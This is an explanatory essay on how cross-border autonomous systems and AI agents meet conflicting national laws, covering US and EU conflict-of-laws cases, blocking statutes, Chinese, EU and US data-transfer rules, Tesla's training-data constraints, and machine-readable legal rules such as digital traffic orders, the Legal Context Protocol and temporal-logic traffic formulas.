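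Judges can answer that question in almost any way they like. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, by a lawyer who worked on the case as a clerk to Justice Blackmun, points out that Scalia quoted the factors selectively. One factor, for example, covers both where the conduct takes place and where its effects occur, but he quoted only the first half, which favoured Britain. Canada proposed a firmer rule, under which the state where the conduct takes place always prevails in a conflict. That would have been more predictable, but it would have let companies harm a foreign market from any country that allowed the conduct. In another antitrust dispute in 2004, the Supreme Court described case-by-case weighing as "too complex to prove workable".

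### The balancing factors in *Aérospatiale*

American courts still weigh interests when they order a party to produce evidence from abroad. A Rallye aircraft crashed in Iowa, and the plaintiffs asked its French state-owned manufacturers for documents. The companies answered some early requests but refused later ones, as another *Throwback Thursday* post on the Transnational Litigation Blog recounts. They insisted that the plaintiffs use the procedures of the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad. A French "blocking statute", which forbids compliance with certain foreign demands, also restricted what they could hand over.

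The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the convention was optional and that plaintiffs did not have to try it first. It told trial courts to consider the facts of each case, and listed five relevant factors from a draft of the Restatement:

- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to obtain it
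- how far refusing would undermine important American interests, or complying would undermine those of the state where the information is located

The court said the French statute could not stop an American court from ordering a party to produce evidence, even if doing so broke French law. The statute mattered only as evidence of how much France cared about keeping particular kinds of information secret. But neither the American order nor the French statute, the court added, could have the "omnipresent effect" it would have in a world with one sovereign.

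Justice Blackmun, joined by three others, would have had courts try the convention first in most cases. He expected that otherwise they would do the weighing badly and rarely use the convention. A presumption in its favor would also have given companies a better idea of what to expect. He was right at least that courts would rarely use it. The Transnational Litigation Blog describes the convention as practically irrelevant in American courts today.

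The judge who weighs the two countries' interests works for one of them. In *From Conflict of Laws to Global Justice*, Lehmann (2011) argues that judges are mistaken to see themselves as organs of a particular state and should aim first at a just decision. Judging this way would help, but even a fair-minded American judge cannot protect a French company from prosecution in France.

### The defence of foreign compulsion

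A defendant that broke one country's law because another country's law required it may ask a court in the first country to excuse the breach. The Transnational Litigation Blog interprets *Hartford Fire* as supporting this defence. Under the Restatement (Fourth), the defendant must show that it would probably have faced severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law, and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The rule goes back to a 1958 case in which Swiss secrecy law prevented a company from producing bank records.

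Courts do not always require both conditions. An American appeals court dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese vitamin C makers because Chinese law required them to coordinate their prices. The Transnational Litigation Blog objects that the companies had shown neither a risk of severe sanctions nor a good-faith effort to avoid the conflict. This objection is important because, if a foreign statute were enough by itself, any government could protect its exporters from American antitrust law by ordering them to form a cartel.

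For an autonomous system, good faith should depend on what the operator did before launch. An operator that asked both governments for an exemption and designed its drone to turn back early would have a strong case, but one that knew about the conflict and launched anyway would not. The system's calculation that it had no legal option should not be enough to show good faith, because the operator may have caused that situation by launching the drone. A successful defence excuses the operator only in the court that accepts it.

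### Bank Melli Iran and the EU blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute forbids people and companies in the EU from complying with certain American sanctions. After leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the United States reimposed sanctions on foreigners who dealt with listed Iranian businesses, even outside American territory. The EU then extended its statute to cover these sanctions. The European Commission can authorise a company to comply only if refusing would seriously harm the company's interests or the EU's.

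Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank on the American list. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue from business in the United States. In 2018 Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for authorisation. The bank sued in Germany, where a contract termination that violates a statutory prohibition is void.

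The EU's Court of Justice answered the German court's questions in December 2021 (*Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran*). The ban on complying with the sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may still end a contract with a listed business without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted to comply with American law, it must prove it had another motive. The court placed the burden on the company because the bank could hardly obtain evidence of what Telekom's managers were thinking.

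Under the third answer, a national court may annul the termination unless the effects on the company would be disproportionate. The court must weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the company's losses, according to the ruling as reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment* (2021). It must also consider that Telekom did not ask the Commission for an exemption. The Court of Justice left the weighing to the court in Hamburg.

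The statute prohibits the reason for an act more than the act itself. Telekom could lawfully have ended the contracts because the bank was unprofitable, but not because it was on the American list. Employees might never write down why they dropped a customer, but an AI agent that checks customers against a sanctions list and cancels the contracts of those on it could log the forbidden reason each time. Deleting the log would only make it harder for the company to prove it had another motive. It would be better for the agent to pause such cases before cancelling anything, so that the company can apply for authorisation.

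The EU reimposed many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The EU and UK Act to Implement the Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025). Where the EU and the United States now both forbid a transaction, a company can obey both by refusing it.

A new conflict may soon arise. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the European Commission to activate the EU's blocking statute to protect the court. On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, gave no clear answer when asked whether it would (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*, 2026). Until the EU acts, the statute does not stop a European software company from ending its service to the court. Once the EU acts,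 even a company that has changed nothing it does could be in Telekom's position.

### Currie's interest analysis

American scholars of the conflict of laws developed more general methods for choosing between two states' laws. In the 1950s and 1960s, Brainerd Currie proposed that judges use each law's purpose to decide whether the state that made it has an interest in applying it to the case. If only one state does, its law applies. New York's highest court reasoned this way in *Babcock v. Jackson* when it found that Ontario had no interest in the passenger's claim.

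Currie called cases in which only one state had an interest "false conflicts". If both states had an interest, he advised judges to look again and interpret the laws with restraint. If the conflict remained, he advised the court to apply its own state's law, because he thought ranking the interests of governments was a job for politicians. He called these cases "true conflicts", but he used the term more broadly than this section does, where it means that nobody can obey both countries' rules. *Hartford Fire* could be a true conflict by his definition, even though the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries.

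People who design autonomous systems could start by reading each rule in light of its purpose, which makes some apparent conflicts disappear. A ban on landing in a nature reserve, for example, may exist to prevent disturbance from routine flights and may have an exception for emergencies. But the operator must find that exception in the law or ask the authority to confirm it. Unlike a judge, a drone operator has no power to decide that a statute does not cover a case, and may still be fined for acting on that conclusion.

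Currie's tie-breaker is to apply the law of the court hearing the case, so it is useless before the system acts, when nobody has sued. An operator could guess which country's courts would hear a later dispute, but that would encourage it to obey whichever country was more likely to catch a violation.

### Baxter's comparison of harm to each policy

William Baxter suggested a different tie-breaker in 1963. Under his test, a court asks which state's policy would suffer more if that state's law were not applied, rather than which policy is better or more important. The course notes *Conflict of Laws* call this method "comparative impairment" and associate it with California.

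In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), California's highest court chose between two states' laws by asking which state's policy would suffer more if its law were not applied. A Nevada casino had served alcohol to two Californians who were already drunk. Driving home, they crossed into California and injured a motorcyclist. California allowed victims to sue the seller of the alcohol, and Nevada did not. The court applied California law because California could not protect people on its roads if bars just across the border were exempt. It reasoned that Nevada's policy would suffer less, since the liability would fall only on businesses that sought Californian customers, and serving drunk people was a crime in Nevada at the time.

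A machine could apply the test in easy cases. Suppose a drone carrying blood samples is over a foreign country when that country orders all drones to land because a medical helicopter is approaching. The drone's home permit allows landings only at approved sites. The drone should land, because staying in the air could defeat the purpose of the foreign order, while one landing in an empty field would hardly weaken the permit system.

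Even when a system cannot obey both countries' rules, its designers should compare the rules in advance and ask both authorities to approve the result. A company that lets its system decide has a financial interest in the outcome, and a delivery company might too often favor the rule that lets it keep operating. The system may also lack facts it needs, such as why a country has closed its airspace. A drone may have only a few minutes of battery left in which to choose, without the months a judge can take to hear from both sides and decide.

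Baxter's test is inconclusive when either choice would completely defeat one state's policy. If the shipping line carries the listed manufacturer's goods, it breaks the embargo, and if it refuses, it does what the other state's law is meant to prevent. An operator could compare the fines instead, but then it would usually follow the rules of the country with the larger market. The shipping line should apply for a licence or an exemption before it accepts the booking. If neither government grants one, it should decline the contract while it can still do so legally.

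## Rules that keep data inside a country

A car that obeys every traffic rule in Shanghai can still put its manufacturer in breach of Chinese law if it sends the day's video to Texas. Autonomous systems need to sense their surroundings to navigate, so they log their position and film pedestrians' faces, number plates and the gates of any barracks they pass. Manufacturers want these recordings to find faults and train better software. A government may allow the car on its roads but object to a foreign company or government holding the recordings.

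Data can also leave a country without anyone sending it. Under China's 2026 guidelines on vehicle data, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, data stored in China counts as exported if someone abroad can view or download it. EU law treats remote access similarly. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. But a transfer under EU law requires a separate recipient, so a company that flies a drone from Hungary to Serbia with video on its memory card makes no transfer if it keeps the video itself.

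### Four kinds of rule

Some rules require data to be stored inside the country, which is data localization in the strict sense. Article 11 of China's 2021 provisions on vehicle data requires companies to keep "important data" in the country. They may send it abroad only if their business requires it and the data passes a government security assessment. Important data includes traffic flows around military zones and video that shows faces or number plates, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The provisions have been in force since October 2021, according to China Justice Observer.

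Chapter V of the EU's GDPR sets conditions for sending personal data out of Europe but does not require that it be stored there. Under Article 45, data can go to a country whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. The Commission's decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme. Without such a decision, Article 46 requires safeguards, usually a contract with clauses that the Commission has drafted. The sender must also check that the other country's law does not make those clauses ineffective. Article 49 adds narrow exceptions, such as when the person concerned explicitly consents.

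The United States bans some data transfers to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025. Section 202.301 forbids American people and companies to knowingly sell or license bulk sensitive data about Americans to those countries or to people and companies linked to them. "Bulk" means, for example, the precise location of more than 1,000 devices or biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people. There is no minimum for data about certain government sites and staff. The rule also restricts supply, employment and investment agreements that would give the same recipients access to such data.

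Other rules limit what companies may hand to foreign courts and police. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the company may have another legal ground for the transfer. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in the EU from unlawful access by foreign governments. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is stricter, barring anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan.

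### Driving data under China's guidelines

The 2021 provisions left carmakers unsure which data was "important". The 2026 guidelines, which eight government departments issued in January, contain 29 tests, which lawyers at the firm Han Kun sort into ten groups. According to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *行稳致远*, driving data can be important if it includes any of the following:

- at least 2,000 hours of original video or 10 million original images, or anything generated from them
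- sensor data from at least 100,000 cars operating in China
- a real face at least 32 pixels across, or a number plate at least 16 pixels across, measured on the shorter side
- information that reveals a sensitive site, such as a military zone or a county government office

A test fleet of 50 cars would reach 2,000 hours in five eight-hour days. The test for remote driving is even stricter, because commands that can steer, brake or start cars in China count as important data however few cars are involved. A company supervising driverless taxis in Shenzhen from a control room in Singapore would therefore probably need an assessment before it began.

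The guidelines relax some rules. Personal data on more than 100,000 people no longer counts as important data because of the number alone (DLA Piper, 2026). But a company must still file a catalogue of its important data, assess the risks itself and then apply for a government assessment. Images and coordinates that count as mapping data need separate approval before that. Huld, in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, calls the process cumbersome and costly, and considers it highly likely that foreign carmakers handle important data.

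### Tesla's training video

Tesla trains its driving software on video from its customers' cars, and most of its computing power for this has been in the United States. In 2021 it opened a data centre in Shanghai to store data from cars sold in mainland China, which satisfied the storage rule but did not give its engineers in Texas any video from those cars to train on.

Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). To work around this, Tesla trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. Bus lanes were one of the hardest problems, because cars may use them only at certain hours and a mistake brings an automatic fine.

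Musk did not name the American rule he had in mind. US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it hard to build a large training centre there, but they do not ban training itself. Even on Musk's account, the two countries' rules did not truly conflict, because neither country required Tesla to train on Chinese video. Tesla could obey both by selling a car less well trained for Chinese roads, which is roughly what it did for a while.

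In February 2025 Tesla sent Chinese customers software for city streets that was less capable than the American version. *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026) reports that Tesla began a month-long free trial in March but suspended it before the month was over. Musk then repeatedly predicted that approval was close, including at Davos in January 2026. Chinese government sources quickly disputed that prediction, according to Electrek, which also said the lack of local training had put Tesla at a disadvantage.

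Tesla eventually built an AI training centre in China, and its vice president Tao Lin said in February 2026 that driving data did not need to leave the country, as Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle* reported. The centre is in Lingang, Shanghai, and Tesla uses approved high-definition maps from Baidu, according to 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉上海数据中心“人去楼空”，相关对接团队全部撤离？*. In August Tesla denied a rumour that it had abandoned the data centre.

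It is unclear how Tesla got past the American obstacle. The Lingang centre may be adapting a model that Tesla had already trained in the United States, which would need far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

On 4 December 2026 Tesla began sending its upgraded assisted-driving software to newer cars in China. The software can handle city intersections and roundabouts under the driver's supervision, but the driver must take over at motorway toll stations, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026). The rollout does not show that China has given the broader approval Tesla wants. Musk said on 3 December that this approval would probably come within the month, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), but he has missed several such targets since 2024.

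### An American warrant for video in Frankfurt

Suppose a company in Lyon runs delivery robots and stores their video in Frankfurt with an American cloud provider. Prosecutors in Virginia believe that one robot filmed a suspect in a fraud case. American and EU law then interact as follows:

1. The prosecutors persuade an American judge to issue a warrant and serve it on the cloud provider in the United States.
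2. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires the provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it keeps the data abroad. Storing the video in Frankfurt makes no difference.
3. The video shows identifiable people, so the GDPR applies. Under Article 48, the warrant has no force in the EU by itself. The EU and the United States have an agreement on legal assistance, but it works through requests to European authorities, which this warrant bypasses.
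4. The provider looks for another legal ground. It needs a reason to disclose the video at all under Article 6, and also a ground in Chapter V for sending it to the United States. Article 49 allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law must recognise that interest. American prosecutors' wish for quicker evidence is unlikely to qualify.
5. The provider asks the American court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have one, while the EU has been negotiating since 2019. Without an agreement, the provider can only ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests.
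6. If the court insists, the provider can disobey and risk penalties for contempt, or comply and risk a European fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The prosecutors can avoid the conflict by sending their request through French or German authorities, or by asking the company in Lyon for help. Going through the authorities is slow, which is one reason Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The EU has since adopted a similar power in its regulation on electronic evidence. From August 2026, judicial authorities in one member state can order a service provider in another to produce data wherever it is stored, with court review if the order conflicts with a non-EU country's law. The EU can therefore hardly object to the principle of reaching data stored abroad, though it can still reasonably object to the lack of safeguards in an American warrant.

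Whether data is subject to American orders depends more on who controls it than on where the server is. European customers often believe that choosing a data centre in Europe protects them from such orders, but in June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee this.

### An agent working across three countries

An AI agent can move data through several countries without its user noticing. Suppose an engineer at a brake maker in Shanghai asks an agent why some of an American carmaker's vehicles stop late. The carmaker lets the agent open a file in Detroit that records the precise movements of 3,000 American cars. The agent's model runs on a European company's server in Frankfurt.

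The American rule applies as soon as the agent can open the file. The agent works for the brake maker, a Chinese company, so the carmaker should assume that giving the agent access gives the brake maker access too, even though the server is in Germany. Because the brake maker is a supplier, the rule allows this access if the carmaker follows federal security requirements, which are meant to stop the brake maker from seeing readable data that identifies people. The rule would ban the carmaker from selling the file to the brake maker.

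Sending the file to Frankfurt doesn't violate any American ban, because Germany is not on the list. But the company running the server is established in the EU, so it must now meet the GDPR's duties for companies that process data on others' behalf, even if none of the drivers has ever visited Europe.

The agent then reports to Shanghai. If its report lists individual trips, the server company is sending personal data to a country without an adequacy decision and needs safeguards under Article 46. If the report contains only the finding that the brakes respond late below −10°C, it contains no personal data and Chapter V does not apply. The agent's working notes need the same care, because if they repeat the trip records and the engineer can open them from Shanghai, the server company has made those records available there.

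Chinese law matters once the engineer saves the report. If an American court later orders the brake maker to produce its copy, the company must first get approval from Chinese authorities under Article 36 of the Data Security Law. Returning the results to Detroit is easier because the Chinese guidelines exempt data that came from abroad for processing. But the exemption ends if the engineer adds personal or important data from China, for example by comparing the American cars with a large Chinese test fleet.

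Most of these problems would disappear if the agent analysed the file in Detroit and sent only its finding to Shanghai. An operator can arrange this if it knows where the file is, where the model runs and who will read the answer, but many operators of cloud-based agents know only where the user is.

### Local processing, regional models and blurring

Processing data on the machine that records it avoids a transfer. China's 2021 provisions encourage companies to process data inside the car unless there is a real need to send it out. For example, a car could report a faded lane marking without uploading the video. This requires more computing power in each car, and engineers cannot search the discarded video for a fault that nobody thought of. Using a server in the same country is cheaper than equipping every car, but foreign staff must have no access to it. A local server also offers no protection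 from a foreign order for the data if a company abroad controls the server.

Tesla's Lingang centre points towards separate regional models, where a company trains or adapts its software in each region and keeps the raw video there. This is realistic for a market as large as China or the EU, but no carmaker will build a training centre for a market as small as Uruguay. Each model also learns from fewer roads. If a car in Chengdu encounters an unusual truck that its software mistakes for open road, the model used in Amsterdam may never be trained on that example.

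Sending the trained model abroad instead of the video may not solve this. The Chinese guidelines also cover the source code and parameters of driving algorithms if they could affect national technological security or the industry's competitiveness, among other tests. 段 and colleagues warn that this test has no clear measure. It does not apply to software that comes installed in a car and cannot be extracted, so a Chinese car can at least leave the country with its driving software installed.

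Removing identifying detail is usually the cheapest measure, since software can blur faces and plates automatically. It has a safety cost, because a pedestrian's face can show whether they have seen the car. It also helps much less than companies might hope:

- In China, blurring addresses the test for faces and plates, but 2,000 hours of blurred video can still be important data because of its volume.
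- The American rule counts bulk data as sensitive even if a company has encrypted it or removed names. For supply agreements, though, these measures can help to satisfy the security requirements.
- Under the GDPR, truly anonymous data can leave freely, but a list of car journeys often identifies a driver by where the car spends each night. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal for a recipient who cannot reverse the process. The company that holds the key must still treat it as personal.

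Encryption is the best protection against an American warrant if the customer in Lyon keeps the only key, because the cloud provider can then hand over only scrambled files. This works for stored video, but an AI model normally has to process the video unencrypted, so the provider running the model could see it during the analysis.

### The case for localization and its costs

Governments have good reasons to keep some data inside the country. A hostile army could use video from 100,000 cars to learn which bridges carry heavy trucks and when soldiers leave their barracks. Once a copy is abroad, no court at home can order its return. Contractual promises are also hard to check. During an inquiry by the Irish regulator, TikTok said it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that some had been on servers there.

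Localization can also help investigators. After a crash, police can seize a server in their own country without asking another state for permission. Norway would have to ask Poland before seizing one in the Gdańsk control room. This benefit justifies requiring a copy of the data at home, but not banning a second copy abroad.

The privacy argument for localization is weaker. Keeping video in a country protects residents from foreign governments but makes the video easier for their own government to obtain. Someone who took part in a banned protest may be safer if the video is stored abroad. Localization can also serve as industrial policy, since foreign companies have to invest locally while domestic rivals already have their data and computers in the country.

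Tesla's experience shows that the costs can be large, but their exact size is unclear. While Tesla waited, BYD and brands backed by Huawei released their own city-driving features. AsiaOne reported that Tesla's sales in China fell by 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while electric car sales overall fell by 4.7%. The data rules cannot explain the whole gap, because Tesla was also waiting for approval of the software itself and its driver-assistance package is expensive by Chinese standards.

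Rules outside China also burden companies. Geopolitechs points out that battery data linked to a vehicle's identification number may be personal data under the GDPR, so Chinese battery makers cannot send it to China without following the GDPR's transfer procedures. This slows work on improving the batteries.

The broader economic estimates are uncertain. In 2021 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes localization and takes money from technology companies, estimated that a one-point rise in its index of data restrictions reduces a country's trade output by 7% over five years. This effect is hard to isolate because countries that restrict data often restrict other things. A 2025 model by the OECD and the World Trade Organization is more informative because it also includes the benefits of rules. In that model, world output would fall by around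 5% if every country fully restricted data flows, and by about 1% if every country removed its rules, because people would trust foreign businesses less. The best results came from allowing transfers under certain conditions.

These results support localization for narrow categories of data, such as video of military sites, and conditions on transfer for most other data. Ordinary street video is harder to classify because large volumes of it can reveal sensitive places when combined. A security assessment is reasonable for such video if the regulator decides quickly.

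Safety data should be easier to send abroad. China exempts reported software vulnerabilities, reported cyber incidents and the source code of updates filed for a recall from its data export procedures. None of these exemptions covers ordinary video of a road crash, and the guidelines can treat footage that reveals police work at an accident as important data. Carmakers may therefore have the most trouble sending their engineers the recordings that could prevent future crashes. An exemption for short clips of crashes and near misses, with faces and plates blurred and sensitive locations removed, would pose little risk to China's security and could save lives in every country where the car is sold.

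## Rules that a machine can read

A driver who crosses from Germany into France picks up the new rules from road signs, a guidebook and the behaviour of other drivers. Software needs the rules before it acts. It has to determine where it is, select the legal system that governs what it is about to do, fetch that system's current rules, and apply them to the situation. Engineers and governments have mostly worked on these four steps separately.

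### Rules as code

*Cracking the Code* (2020), an OECD working paper by Mohun and Roberts, proposes that governments publish an official version of their rules that software can run. Governments write rules in prose, and every bank, agency or software company that needs a rule in its systems translates it into code separately. The translations can differ, so two programs may give the same person different answers. Under the proposal, drafters would write the code alongside the prose, because turning a sentence into code exposes gaps in it. New Zealand officials tried coding existing laws in 2018 and found it hard where nobody had drafted them with software in mind.

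Many early projects dealt with taxes and benefits. These suit the method because most of the inputs are numbers or yes-or-no facts, and the claimant deals with one known government. But a machine near a border first has to determine which government's rules to apply.

### Knowing the position

An ordinary phone under an open sky can find its location to within about five metres, and self-driving cars do much better by comparing their sensor readings with a detailed map. An error of five metres matters in Saltney, on the edge of Chester, where the border between England and Wales runs along a residential street. The default speed limit on a lit street is 30 mph in England and 20 mph in Wales. A self-driving van that cannot determine which side it is on should keep to 20 mph, which is legal on both.

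False satellite signals are more dangerous than small position errors, because a drone with the wrong position may load the wrong country's rules without warning. An AI agent has no physical position of this sort, so its software has to start with the legal question of which country's rules apply.

### Rules that select other rules

Choosing the legal system is usually simple for rules of the road, which come from the territory the car is in. It is harder for compensation, contracts and inheritance, where a judge uses conflict-of-laws rules. Markovich's *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws* (2019) shows how to write these rules in formal logic.

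An ordinary rule is a pair (a, x), meaning that if the facts a hold, x is obligatory. One example is (red light, stop). A conflict-of-laws rule is a pair (A, N), where A is a class of cases and N is a country's entire legal system. Its output is a set of laws, and the judge must then find the rule in that set that settles the dispute.

Lawyers resolve many clashes between one country's laws by preferring the newer or more specific statute. This does not work between countries, because they treat one another's legal systems as equals. In Markovich's account, each fact in a cross-border case links it to a country, and the legislature decides which fact matters most for each class of cases.

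Markovich illustrates this with the true story of Sándor Farkas, who left his house in the Hungarian countryside, lived in France for decades with a girlfriend and became a French citizen. When he died, his siblings asked a Hungarian notary for the house. The notary had to go through three steps:

1. Hungarian conflict rules pointed to the law of his citizenship at death, which was French.
2. French law has its own conflict rules, which pointed to the law of the place where a building stands, in this case Hungary.
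3. Starting again with the Hungarian conflict rules would have led back to France, and so on forever. A Hungarian provision broke the loop by telling the notary to apply Hungarian inheritance law once the foreign law had referred the case back.

Lawyers call this referral *renvoi*. A program that applied only the first step would select the wrong law, and one without the stopping rule would never finish.

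The choice may not have affected who got the house, since neither country's law automatically gives an unmarried partner a share. The accident in Badajoz is a clearer example. Suppose the pedestrian from Cork sues the taxi operator 18 months later. Spanish law contains the rule (more than one year has passed, dismiss the claim), and Irish law contains the rule (more than two years have passed, dismiss the claim).

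| Selecting rule | Law selected | Time limit | Result after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| (traffic injury, law of the place of injury) | Spanish | One year | Too late |
| (traffic injury, law of the victim's home) | Irish | Two years | The claim proceeds |

The facts and both countries' time limits are the same in each row. European courts would use the first selecting rule for this claim, so the pedestrian would lose.

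Selecting rules also change. For deaths since August 2015, an EU regulation normally applies the law of the country where the person habitually lived, and member states bound by it cannot refer cases back to one another. A Hungarian notary would now apply French law to the Farkas house. Software that stored both countries' inheritance laws correctly but kept the old selecting rule would apply the wrong country's law.

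Markovich leaves some problems for later work, including referrals to a third country and the classification of cases. Classification is probably harder for a machine. A passenger's broken arm in a taxi could fall under contract law or accident law, and someone has to decide which before the machine can apply any rule that selects a country's law.

### Fetching the rules of a road

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been developing specifications for the "management of electronic traffic regulations", or METR. They describe how road rules could get from the authorities that make them to the vehicles that must follow them. The aim is to give vehicles data they can rely on as official and current, with a way to report conflicts between the data and road signs. A common design is useful only if authorities publish their rules, which can take a long time, as it has in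 Britain.

English authorities set speed limits, one-way streets and parking restrictions through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents, usually on paper. According to the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a 2018 government report found that the information was hard to obtain and in no standard format, and that companies had to collect it by hand. The department has since built a central service that holds digital versions of the orders, which anyone can use for free after registering. The service entered public beta in October 2025, according to *Digital TRO project enters ‘beta phase’* (Huseyin, 2025).

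Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary make regulations requiring English authorities to supply information about their traffic orders. Welsh ministers can do the same for Wales. The regulations can cover permanent, experimental and temporary orders, including those for special events and those made years ago. They must specify who receives the data, when and in what form.

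The transport secretary has been slow to use this power. The department consulted on draft regulations in January 2025 (Moran, 2025, *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders*). Companies expected a start date in July 2025, then October, then some time in 2026 (TransportXtra, *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*). On 29 September 2026 the regulations had still not gone before Parliament, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay, which sells software to councils, expected them to have about 12 weeks to put new orders into the digital format once the regulations pass. It also tells councils that the act "already" makes digital orders a legal requirement, but section 93 only allows ministers to impose one.

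The government is giving each English highway authority £37,000 towards the cost, whatever its size. That may pay for software to handle new orders, but a large county could have decades of old ones to convert. The department says its data format can express a significant majority of orders but fits some older ones poorly.

Even a complete collection would leave out rules that a car needs. Section 93 does not cover Scotland, and its list of orders does not include default speed limits. In Wales, national legislation sets the 20 mph default, and a council makes an order only where it wants an exception. A van's software could download every order for Saltney and still be unable to determine whether the limit on an ordinary street was 20 or 30 mph, because no order mentioned that street.

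### The Legal Context Protocol

The parties to a contract can choose its governing law, so an AI agent that buys something abroad needs to find out which law the seller proposes. On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, released the Legal Context Protocol, a standard meant to help with this. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists Google, IBM and Wayfair among the founding contributors.

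The seller places a small file at a fixed address on its website. Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, this file has to contain only the address of the seller's terms, which must be a document that the agent can download. Sellers can add further information at four levels of assurance. At the second level, a purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the file and downloads the terms.
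2. It computes the document's fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text.
3. It compares this with the fingerprint in the seller's offer, and stops if they differ.
4. It checks the terms against its owner's instructions, such as a list of acceptable jurisdictions.
5. It saves a copy of the terms, pays, and gets a receipt containing the same fingerprint.

If the goods are faulty, either side can then prove which terms applied. The third level adds a signed acceptance. In the worked example in *Appendix A* of Legal Context Protocol, the buyer's agent may not sign a $25,000 commitment until a person has reviewed it. The fourth level adds details such as procedures for arbitration and returns.

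The protocol does not require the seller to state the governing law. Legal Context Protocol's *Schema*, a draft list of the protocol's fields, includes "governing jurisdiction" only as an optional entry under dispute resolution. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, examined the version published at launch and found that the only required entry was the address of the terms. A seller could therefore follow the standard with terms that don't specify a country.

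The "governing jurisdiction" entry is also ambiguous. A contract can choose English law but send disputes to arbitrators in Singapore, and the entry could describe either place. In the worked example, the buyer accepts terms from "USA, EU, UK", but none of these has a single contract law. American contract law is mostly state law, each EU country has its own, and Scottish law differs from English law. Accepting "USA" would therefore leave it unclear whether New York or Texas law governed the purchase. A separate, required entry for the governing law, precise enough to name a state or province, would easily fix this.

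The American Arbitration Association says the protocol can be used to prove an agreement but does not make it enforceable. The protocol also covers only what the parties can choose for themselves. In the medal sale, they cannot choose whether French criminal law applies.

Four Pillars expects better-than-average adoption, since publishing one file takes a seller almost no effort. It thinks widespread use is less certain, because nobody has to comply and the benefit comes only in the occasional dispute. Much depends on whether the main agent payment protocols accept the standard by default. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which are behind some of those protocols, are not founding contributors and could build the same functions into their own systems.

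### A traffic rule as a formula

One way to let a machine apply a rule is to write it in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). The traffic code was often too imprecise to translate directly, so they also drew on court decisions. They tested the formulas on recordings of real motorway traffic.

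One of these rules concerns the distance to the car in front. A car must stay far enough behind to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes suddenly. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the driver has a short time to restore it. With three seconds allowed for this, a simplified version of the formula is:

G((S ∧ F ∧ ¬O≤3s C) → d ≥ D)

The formula means that whenever another car is ahead in the same lane and has not cut in within the last three seconds, the actual gap d must be at least the required gap D. G means "at every moment", and O≤3s means "at some moment in the last three seconds". S means that the other car is in the same lane, F that it is in front, and C that it is cutting in. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if, then".

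If both cars can brake equally hard, the required gap is

D = vt + v²/2b − u²/2b

where v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the slower or equally fast car ahead, t is the reaction time and b is the braking rate. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) behind one travelling at 25. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, D is 15 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 32 metres.

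If this car crosses from Saarbrücken into France, 32 metres is no longer enough. The French highway code requires a gap of at least the distance the car covers in two seconds, so D becomes 2v, or 60 metres. The rest of the formula can stay the same if French law allows the same time after someone cuts in, which a lawyer would need to check. The car should start dropping back before the border, because otherwise it would have to brake sharply or violate the French rule for several seconds.

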